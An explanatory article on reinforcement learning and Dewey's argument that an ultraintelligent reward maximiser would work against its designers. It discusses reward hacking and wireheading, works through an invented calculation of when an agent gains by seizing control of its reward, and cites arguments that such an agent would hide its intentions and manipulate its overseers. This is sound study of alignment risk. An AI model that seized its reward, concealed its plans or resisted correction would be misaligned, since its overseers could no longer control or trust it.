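# Ultraintelligent reinforcement learning agents and whether they would work against their designers

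## What is a reinforcement learning agent, and what would make one ultraintelligent?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns or computes how to act from a numerical reward that follows its actions. Good behaviour is whatever brings in more reward over time, and nobody tells the agent which actions are right. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, traces the idea to experimenters in animal psychology such as Thorndike and Skinner, who taught cats and pigeons to unlock boxes and play games using only rewards and punishments. Today RL is a standard stage in training large language models.

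An ultraintelligent agent far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. In 2011 the researcher Daniel Dewey argued that an ultraintelligent reinforcement learning (RL) agent would work at cross-purposes with its designers, because its final goal would be reward and theirs is not. How much his argument covers depends on what "RL agent" means, since the name applies to two rather different kinds of machine.

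### The loop of action, observation and reward

An RL agent acts, its environment changes and returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces this loop with a thermostat. The target is 70°F, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

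Suppose the heater warms the room by 2 degrees per step, the room cools by 1 degree per step with the heater off, and the room starts at 65. The policy "on below 70, off otherwise" then produces temperatures of 67, 69, 71, 70, 69, 71 and so on, with a reward of 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step. A thermostat stuck on "on" would heat the room past the rewarded band, so its rewards would be 0, 1, 1 and then 0 from then on.

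What an RL agent tries to make large is its return, the sum of all rewards from now on. Usually each later reward counts for a little less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, the sensible thermostat has a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 9. The stuck one gets 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and sets how far ahead the agent looks. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets γ as the chance that the interaction continues for another step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 acts as if it had about a hundred steps left. For that agent, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

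The value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. Under the sensible policy, the value of 67 degrees is 10, of 65 degrees 9, and of 63 degrees 8.1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as the immediate measure of performance and value as the long-run measure. At 65 degrees, neither action brings a reward on the next step, so an agent with γ = 0, which considers only the next reward, has no reason to prefer heating. An agent that goes by value prefers heating because heating now leads to a return of 9, while waiting one step first leads to 8.1.

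Some agents also have a world model, a representation of how the environment responds to actions. For the thermostat, this consists of two facts, "on adds 2" and "off takes away 1". The two kinds of RL agent differ mainly in whether they use a world model to work out their actions.

### Planners and trained networks

Before it acts, a planner uses its world model and reward function to predict what each action would lead to and calculate the expected reward. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, so "reward maximiser" describes it literally. A thermostat that planned would simulate heating and waiting, get expected rewards of 9 and 8.1, and switch the heater on.

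A policy can also be produced by training a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters). In the simplest case, the network starts out acting more or less at random. After each trial, a training algorithm shifts the parameters slightly so that actions which preceded a high return become more probable. Murphy describes these methods, called policy gradient methods, as searching directly for parameters that raise the expected return. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, but the network itself need not estimate the reward or receive it as an input, and it continues to act without reward once training stops.

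If the designers now want 60 degrees instead of 70, they can give the planner a new reward function, and it will change its behaviour on the next step. The trained network will keep heating the room to 70 until somebody trains it again, because past reward strengthened its habit of heating whenever the temperature is below 70. OECS notes that agents that rely on stored values from past experience also can't easily adjust when conditions change.

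The two kinds overlap. Many systems learn a world model by trial and error and then plan with it, and a large network trained only by reinforcement could learn to do something like planning internally. Whether such networks end up pursuing reward is an empirical question, which a later section discusses. But concluding that a system wants reward because it was trained on reward requires a step that isn't needed in the argument about planners.

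### AIXI, the ideal planner

The limiting case of the planner is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It is a planner that starts with no knowledge of its environment and considers every computable possibility. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives it in one line. In cycle *k* of a life that lasts *m* cycles, AIXI takes the action

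$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the true description of the environment. When run on the universal computer *U* with the agent's actions as input, it outputs observations *o* and rewards *r*. AIXI keeps every program that agrees with what it has seen so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length ℓ(*q*), so simpler explanations count for more, as in Ockham's razor. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums are a look-ahead search like a chess program's, except that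 AIXI averages over all the replies the environment might give instead of assuming the opponent's best reply.

If AIXI were put in charge of the thermostat, it would not know at first what a heater is. "The heater warms the room" would be one of infinitely many programs it considers. "The heater warms the room except on every seventh step" would be a longer program and so would have less weight. A few steps of experience would eliminate most of the others. AIXI's equation adds up only rewards, so the temperature of the room enters the calculation only so far as it affects them.

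Nobody can run AIXI, because its formula is only limit-computable: a computer given ever more time could approach the right answer but never confirm that it had reached it. A scaled-down approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pacman without being given the rules. Hutter argues that AIXI is nonetheless the most intelligent agent possible, in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This claim is weaker than it sounds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2015 result by Leike and Hutter that the weights depend on the choice of the computer *U*, and that with a perverse choice AIXI starts out convinced that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. It may then never depart from that policy, and so never learn that the belief is wrong.

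So AIXI is useful mainly as a clear example of a capable agent whose only aim is reward. Hutter himself asked whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly or "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers", and described most such questions as unexplored.

### How language models learn from reward

The systems most people now know as AI are trained neural networks. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, then to imitate example answers to instructions. RL comes after that and takes two main forms.

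Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers the first:

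$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A lead of one point corresponds to about 73 per cent and a lead of two points to about 88 per cent. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 examples for the imitation stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because they want to raise scores without losing the model's existing abilities.

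This is a shortened version of the thermostat's loop. The prompt is the state, and the whole answer is a single action. The episode then ends, so there is no next state and there are no later rewards to discount. Tasks with many turns have more of the original loop's structure.

When a program can check the result, training doesn't need a model of human preferences. A language model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 gets reward 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. If it is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, it gets reward 1 if the code passes a few tests, such as returning 55 for the tenth number. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and developers used it to train the "reasoning" models that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Lambert summarises it as repeatedly sampling several answers to each question and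 adjusting the parameters towards the correct ones. Developers often drop questions that the model always or never gets right, because it can't learn from a question when all its answers get the same score. They keep those it solves perhaps 20 to 80 per cent of the time.

Lambert writes that the algorithm makes behaviours "that are correlated with correct answers" more likely, which may include lucky tricks as well as careful reasoning. Reward can also shape the released model indirectly. Several 2026 recipes apply RL to a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train one final model to match them, so part of the final model's behaviour comes from specialists that were shaped by reward.

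### True reward and proxy reward

In all these cases, the reward measures only part of what the designers want. The thermostat's owner wants people to be comfortable, but the reward depends on a temperature reading and is just as high when the agent heats an empty house. The true reward is a score for outcomes that would express exactly what the designers want, while the proxy reward is the one the agent gets.

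Designers use proxies because they have nothing better. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that properties such as truthfulness or safety are hard to define in code. RLHF reduces many people's judgements, which vary with context, to one number. When another AI model does the judging, the number reflects that model's blind spots. Even a checkable result, which looks more reliable, covers only what the checker tests. In the Fibonacci case, a function that returned the right values for the tested inputs and nonsense for all others would earn full reward.

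Wang and colleagues call a proxy reward misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true reward. A proxy that doubled every true score would be harmless, since the order would stay the same. Problems arise when the proxy scores a worse output above a better one or gives both the same score.

Experimenters measure the gap between the proxy and the true reward by holding back a better score for comparison. In the coding experiments of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the proxy is the score on the tests used in training, and the true reward is the score on a fuller set of tests not used in training. A solution counts as a hack when it does well on the training tests but badly on the fuller set. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint. On the questions with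 hints, the proxy rewards the hinted answer, while the true reward is given for the correct one. In some of the paper's other tasks, a stronger language model supplies part of the "true" score, which is reasonable for an experiment, but such a score is still only a more careful proxy.

The existence of a true reward is also an assumption. RL researchers often appeal to the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. Murphy concludes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Even where a suitable signal exists, it may have to depend on a long history, because one can seldom tell from a single moment whether someone has done what was asked.

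### Ultraintelligence

The word "ultraintelligent" comes from the statistician Irving John Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beats everyone at mathematics but is mediocre at running a business does not qualify.

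Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The definition does imply that the first ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. But an explosion also requires that each improvement not make the next so much harder that progress stalls, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

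Good's definition concerns only ability, not what the machine is for or whether it learns from reward. Hutter's work supplies a version specific to RL, in which intelligence is the ability to collect reward across a large range of environments. On this measure, an ultraintelligent RL agent could get more reward than any human in practically any setting, whatever the reward is for. AIXI would meet that description if anyone could run it. Good expected the first real ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is much closer to a trained network than to a planner like AIXI.

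Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

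## Are ultraintelligent reinforcement learning agents likely to be built?

Developers could build an ultraintelligent RL agent in two ways. They could let an agent learn almost everything by trial and error, with little human data, or they could start with a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and add more and more RL. Most AI researchers work on language models, and most forecasts of very capable AI within a few years are about them. But Dewey's argument is about an agent whose final goal is reward, and an agent that learned from scratch would fit that description better.

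### Learning from experience

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the theoretical case for learning from scratch. Its hypothesis is that perception, language, planning, social skill and most other abilities people call intelligence all serve the single goal of getting reward in a complicated world. For example, a squirrel that acts only to keep its hunger down has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are, so it doesn't need a separate goal for each skill.

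The reward can be trivial. Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect very many, it would have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps set up a pebble-collecting corporation. They infer that the path to general intelligence may depend little on which reward the agent gets. If so, an agent's great ability is not evidence that its reward is sensible.

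The best possible pebble collector would plausibly be intelligent, but training might never produce it. "Reward is enough" only conjectures that powerful RL agents in rich environments will in practice become generally intelligent, and it gives no guarantee about how much experience this would take. Its main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose reward was 0 until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that signal, AlphaZero learned the openings, tactics and endgames of Go, and the same method worked for chess and shogi. The paper acknowledges that such games are far narrower than the natural world.

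TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) included the complaint that the thesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The complaint is fair to the hypothesis, since one can describe nearly any behaviour after the fact as maximising some reward, but less fair to the conjecture about training, which could turn out false. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) objected to using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues had noted that one number can represent a weighted mix of several objectives, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

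Four years later, Silver and Sutton (2025) turned the conjecture into a forecast. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predicted that a new generation of agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own interactions with the world, and called the transition imminent. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and can't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Their example is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through RL with a proof checker.

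They also want rewards to come from the consequences of an action instead of from an expert's opinion of it. An expert who judges cake recipes by reading them can only reward recipes that look good on paper. If the reward depends on whether people like the taste of the cake, the agent can discover a recipe that the expert would have rejected. The journalist Jeremy Kahn recalls, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026), that when DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators took one of its moves for a mistake, but the move later proved a key to winning the game. Human raters who scored each move might well have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

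The agents in this forecast would run for months or years and act through computers, laboratory instruments and other equipment. They could plan with a world model. Silver and Sutton accept that people would have fewer chances to intervene and might find the agents harder to interpret. They propose to keep the agents useful by adapting the reward to users' feedback.

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue this route. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to a person cited by Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*. Kahn also reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding) at the time. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government body,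 also invested and offered access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing infrastructure, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

As of September, Ineffable had hired six people it calls cofounders, four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. One of the four, Junhyuk Oh, will run its RL work. In 2025 he was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms, and Kahn takes his arrival as a hint that Ineffable will try to automate part of its own research. Neither of Kahn's articles describes a system that the company has trained. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but the evidence that it can work still comes from programs like AlphaZero and AlphaProof.

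### Adding RL to language models

The language-model route has produced far more general systems. Kahn summarises the purists' objection that human knowledge limits a language model twice, because the model learns from what people have written and RL then rewards what people like. This describes the first chatbots better than it describes current models. When a program checks a proof or runs code, the model can earn reward for a solution that every human rater would have disliked.

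Developers rarely publish how much of their training compute (the total computation that training uses) goes to RL, so the current share is hard to establish. Silver and Sutton charted RL's share of the whole field's effort and computation over the years, but they present the chart as a sketch, not a measurement. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, judged that language models' abilities came overwhelmingly from pretraining (the text-prediction stage), with a relatively small but growing contribution from RL.

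There is some indirect evidence about how much the extra RL improved models. In early 2025 there were decent reasons to expect a sudden leap from it, especially in programming, where results are easy to check. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked at the length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it was doubling about every 135 days, which over a full year means a 6.5-fold increase instead of a 3.3-fold one. Greenblatt concluded that large increases in RL had come with somewhat faster progress, but no very large jump.

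His figures are more than a year old, and this kind of measurement is becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). AI systems at Google DeepMind now help researchers to design new models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). But this is still some way from doing the whole job, and Owen concluded from early evidence from a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet automate AI research (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

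### Reasons for doubt

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft, which are closed problems with one precisely defined reward, but did not extend to open-ended problems in the real world. They argue that the world is full of usable reward signals, such as exam results, profit, energy consumption and heart rate.

An agent can have a reward signal and still be unable to learn from it, though. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a science agent that tries to reduce global warming and gets its reward from measurements of carbon dioxide. The level in the atmosphere responds slowly, and one agent's experiments would hardly change it, so the reward would carry almost no information about which experiments were good. A reward for strong materials is more practical because a simulator can return an answer quickly, but then the agent learns how materials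 behave in the simulator, including its errors. Real trials avoid those errors but take time. Silver and Sutton point out that even a drug that AI helped to design needs trials that can't be finished overnight, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

Human data may also remain necessary to get learning started, because RL can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes earns reward. An agent that typed at random on 27 keys would produce one particular line of 20 characters about once in 4 × 10²⁸ attempts, so rewarding that line would teach it nothing. A pretrained language model might write a correct line once in five attempts, which is often enough for RL to work. AlphaProof, too, began with human proofs.

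Silver and colleagues partly anticipated this difficulty. They observe that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions, so in some environments an agent needs knowledge from the start. They also note that an agent can learn from more than its reward, for example by predicting what it will observe next or by watching other agents. These are good reasons to think RL could go well beyond games, but they make it less likely that the first agent to do so will have learned without human help.

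### How soon?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made its expected dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, although he required the machine to be far better than any human.

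The biggest single piece of evidence Lifland and colleagues offer is METR's estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI. They calculate from this that AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7-fold. But METR would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation gives only about 1.2 at the low end. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was below 4 per cent under even the group's most aggressive model, so the new result is a reason to check the estimate as well as to revise the model.

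The forecast also draws on evidence from outside METR. The superhuman researcher arrives in mid-2028 if the speed-up that developers report in their own work keeps growing exponentially, and in late 2027 if Anthropic's published automation levels keep rising. Both calculations use companies' reports about themselves. The group has been open about its mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their well-known scenario, *AI 2027*, and later revised this to about 75 per cent.

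Google DeepMind's evidence suggests a slower pace. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* stated that its main finding on this subject was that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research end to end, although some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements are in tension, but both can be true if AI now does much of the work and the steps that still need people, or more computing power, set the overall pace. Google's finding also doesn't refute METR's estimate, which concerns a different company.

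Very capable AI might not require a single agent that outperforms everyone. In June 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Hutter, published a report on how AI could go from human-level to superhuman, and on the obstacles to this. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a thousand copies of a human-level system would become a hundred million in five years if their number grew tenfold each year, and together they could amount to a superintelligence. Such a collective would meet Good's definition only if its members worked together well enough to count as one machine.

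A date of 2027 therefore depends heavily on what one or two companies report about themselves, and it could easily be years too early. But the more cautious evidence is about how fast AI research is going now, and it gives no reason to think that progress will stop short of ultraintelligence.

### Which route leads to a reward maximiser?

Silver and Sutton's agents would be much closer to the reward maximiser of the classic argument. Like the planner in the previous section, they could choose actions by predicted reward, and they would do so over a long life with wide access to the world.

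Byrnes contrasts what RL agents and language models learn from watching people. An RL agent that sees a man queue and get an ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it has no reason to queue unless ice cream is good for its own reward. A language model in pretraining learns to produce whatever the human writer produced next, so it copies human behaviour directly, with no reward involved. Byrnes therefore takes the apparent niceness of today's chatbots as some evidence that they really are nice, but would not draw the same conclusion about an agent that learned from experience.

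Even that agent might not maximise reward exactly. Byrnes notes that agents of this type generally judge complex plans by a learned value function, which can be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried. He compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug because their learned values count against taking it, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to it.

The routes may also merge. Silver and Sutton count DeepSeek's reasoning models, which are language models further trained with RL, among the early signs of their new era. If developers train language models for longer on tasks with rewards from the outside world, human text will probably account for less of what the models do. On present evidence, the first ultraintelligent agent is more likely to descend from these models than from AlphaZero. It would then begin by imitating people, and how closely it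 came to resemble a reward maximiser would depend on its later training.

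## Why would such an agent work at cross-purposes with its designers?

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, claimed that in the real world people can use RL only to define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and inferred that such agents would "often work at cross-purposes to us". This argument is about an agent that is a reward maximiser by definition, so it doesn't depend on how closely a trained system would resemble one.

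In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) wrote that AI systems should be useful to humans, but that except in special cases nobody knows the right utility function (a score for how desirable each outcome is) in advance. RL is appealing because it seems to spare designers the job of writing one. They only have to recognise what they want when they see it and reward the agent for it. Hutter expected people to be the part of the agent's environment that dictates what is good and bad, and Dewey asked whether they could keep that position.

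### From an abstract agent to a physical machine

In Hutter's model, the agent and its environment are separate computers that interact only by exchanging actions, observations and rewards. Neither can access the other's memory.

Dewey replaced this with what he called an agent implementation, a physical structure that carries out the agent's policy as long as nothing in its surroundings interferes. Its environment is the real world, where a power cut can stop it and an engineer can rewrite it. That world also contains everything involved in delivering the reward, including the sensor, the cable, the program that adds up the score and the person who decides what deserves a reward. If the thermostat from the first section were a robot with arms, it would be meant to get a reward when the room is close to 70°F, but the reward would actually depend on a certain signal from a sensor on the wall.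 The robot could get the same signal in a freezing room by holding a warm cup against the sensor.

The agent that Dewey put into this world is called AI-RL. In slightly simplified notation, at step *k* of a life of *m* steps it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{f} P(f \mid h, a_k)\,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,]$$

Here *h* is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and each *f* is one way the future could go. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. If one action brings 10 points for certain and another has a 40% chance of bringing 30, the agent takes the second, because its expected reward is 12 points. As with AIXI, the bracket contains only rewards.

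AIXI's probabilities come from the lengths of programs, but Dewey left *P* open, so his argument doesn't depend on AIXI's impossible computations. Some early readers thought this hid the hard problem of how a machine should reason about a world that contains the machine itself. An agent like AIXI, which treats itself as outside the world, might wreck its own hardware without realising it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* concludes that an RL agent may therefore never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. But AI-RL's formula allows *P* to come from a world model that includes the agent's own circuits, and a developer who wanted a capable robot would have good reason to supply one.

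### The argument

Designers can get AI-RL to clean a river by rewarding it when the river gets cleaner. The clean river is then an instrumental goal for the agent, valuable only for the reward it brings, whereas the designers care about the river and use the reward as a tool. While the arrangement holds, this difference doesn't show in the agent's behaviour. But if the agent finds a way to get more reward without cleaning the river, it will choose that. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a grizzly bear that realises it can simply take the fish.

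The designers want a more intelligent agent because it would be better at cleaning rivers, but it would also be better at finding ways to make its reward stop depending on the state of the rivers. They can't easily get one ability without the other, because both come from being able to predict the results of actions.

Laid out as premises, the argument and the later questions that test it are:

1. The agent's final goal is the reward it observes. (Do agents trained on reward come to pursue reward?)
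2. What the designers want matters to the agent only as a means, and only while reward depends on it. (Could designers make the reward function track human values closely enough?)
3. At some point, the agent can expect more reward from breaking that dependence than from obeying. (Would a capable agent take control of its own reward?)
4. More intelligence makes the agent more useful, and also better at breaking the dependence. (Does the gap between reward and intention grow with capability in experiments?)
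5. The designers would want to restore the dependence, and the agent would expect less reward if they did. (Why would a mismatch of goals turn into a conflict over control?)
6. Designers who want a very capable agent would build one like this. (Which designs would avoid the argument, and what would they give up?)

The premise about final goals is true of AI-RL by definition, though not of a trained network. Dewey thought designers could avoid building such an agent, and proposed "value learners", which would learn what to value instead of maximising reward.

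The argument is mainly about reward tampering, which much of the literature calls wireheading. The name comes from a 1950s experiment in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. An agent could also do harm by maximising a badly chosen reward function without tampering with it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that present-day reward hacking requires better specified rewards, whereas wireheading requires systems in which the agent can't gain control of its reward signal. Even a perfectly chosen reward function would not stop AI-RL from replacing the signal.

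Understanding people better would not solve the problem either. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI safety, replied that a machine able to learn those values would not necessarily be motivated to serve them. Muehlhauser is clearly right about AI-RL. The agent would use its knowledge of human values to predict what earns reward and what might make people try to switch it off.

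### When would seizing the reward pay?

Whether an agent would get more reward by seizing control of it depends heavily on the numbers, as an invented example shows. An agent runs for 1,000 steps and can earn at most 1 point per step. If it obeys throughout, it earns 900 points, because its work sometimes falls short. If it instead tries to seize control of its reward, it spends the first 50 steps earning nothing. If it succeeds, it earns 1 point on each of the remaining 950 steps. If it fails, people switch it off and it earns nothing.

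With a chance *p* of success, the attempt is worth 950*p* points on average. The agent therefore tries when

$$950\,p > 900, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{900}{950} \approx 0.95$$

If the agent has a 90% chance of successfully taking over, it expects 855 points from trying, so it obeys. At 96% it expects 912, so it tries. Its goal is the same in both cases, so a long record of obedience may show only that the agent has not yet had a good enough opportunity. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a system may behave as intended during training while planning to take control after deployment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an agent at risk of being shut down for tampering would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan.

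The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Obedience earns | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 900 | 95% |
| Obedience pays less | 500 | 53% |
| After a failed attempt, the agent goes back to work as before | 900 | 47% |
| Obedience pays less, and the agent goes back to work after failing | 500 | 5% |
| The agent runs for 100,000 steps | 90,000 | 90% |
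| The agent runs for only 100 steps | 90 | Never pays |

The consequences of failure matter about as much as the reward for success. An agent that would lose only 50 steps by failing will try at much worse odds than one that people would switch off. A short life also protects the designers, because the agent has no time to make up what it lost in the attempt. Silver and Sutton forecast agents that would run for months or years and so would not have that limit.

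A smarter agent in this example has a better chance of seizing the reward, but it also does its job better, so it earns more by obeying and needs a higher chance of success before seizure is worthwhile. If it earned more than 950 points by obeying, even a certain seizure would leave it worse off. Designers could raise its reward to that level, but an agent that gets nearly full reward whatever it does learns very little about what they want. The 900 points for obeying also depend on people keeping to the arrangement for the whole run. If they might change the reward or replace the agent, obedience is worth less. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't establish Dewey's conclusion, which also requires the agent's chance of successful seizure to grow faster than the benefit of doing the job well. That is plausible for a long-lived agent with wide access to the world, and much less plausible for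 one that answers a single question and stops.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made a similar comparison at the same conference as Dewey, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes it. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, including its reward. Let *P* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it can get without the box, where 1 is the maximum. Going for the box is worth at least *P*, and ignoring it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). With *r* = 0.9, going for the box is certain to be the better choice once *P* passes about 91%, and an agent that explores can push *P* as close to 1 as it likes if the box exists. Ring and Orseau wrote their arguments formally, but Hibbard points out that they are not complete proofs. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later gave a more careful version.

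### What Hutter and Omohundro had said earlier

Hutter anticipated part of the problem in 2003, when he wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He said this was a problem with any intelligence superior to humans, not just AIXI. If there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack directly into its reward. But he thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the consequences.

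This reassurance holds only if the agent hacks its reward carelessly. If the agent in the example seized its reward, let its batteries run down and stopped after 500 steps, it would get at most 450 points and would have done better to obey. If it also kept its batteries charged, it would get both the reward and the long life. A person might refuse even a drug with no side effects because they care about things other than pleasure, but AIXI's only goal is to maximize reward. Hutter's later work drops the reassurance. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) states that RL does not work well for generally intelligent agents, because they have an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor for maximum reward".

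The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of Dewey's. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained the exception using the example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can skip the chess and increase the number directly. If its goal is for certain things to happen in the world, he said, the problem does not arise.

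The two views are compatible. A robot that aims to win games has a reason to keep false entries out of the counter, because they would mislead it about how well it was doing. But a robot that aims for a high count, as AI-RL does by definition, has a reason to make false entries and then to stop anyone from correcting them.

### The first replies

In the draft of Dewey's *Learning What to Value* that circulated in April 2011, the argument was in an appendix called "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly", and the abstract did not mention reinforcement learning. Tyler (2011), in a newsgroup thread with the same title, praised the paper as one of the most important he had come across lately. Curt Welch, who regarded people as reinforcement learning machines too, complained in the thread that Dewey seemed not to know which field he was writing about. The published abstract focused on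 reinforcement learning.

Welch accepted that reward maximisers would wirehead if they became too intelligent, but objected that Dewey's alternatives would too. Any machine that picks actions by their value needs hardware to calculate that value, so one can always describe it as two machines, one that produces a number and one that tries to make the number large. A sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it could alter the first machine, whether that machine is inside or outside the agent.

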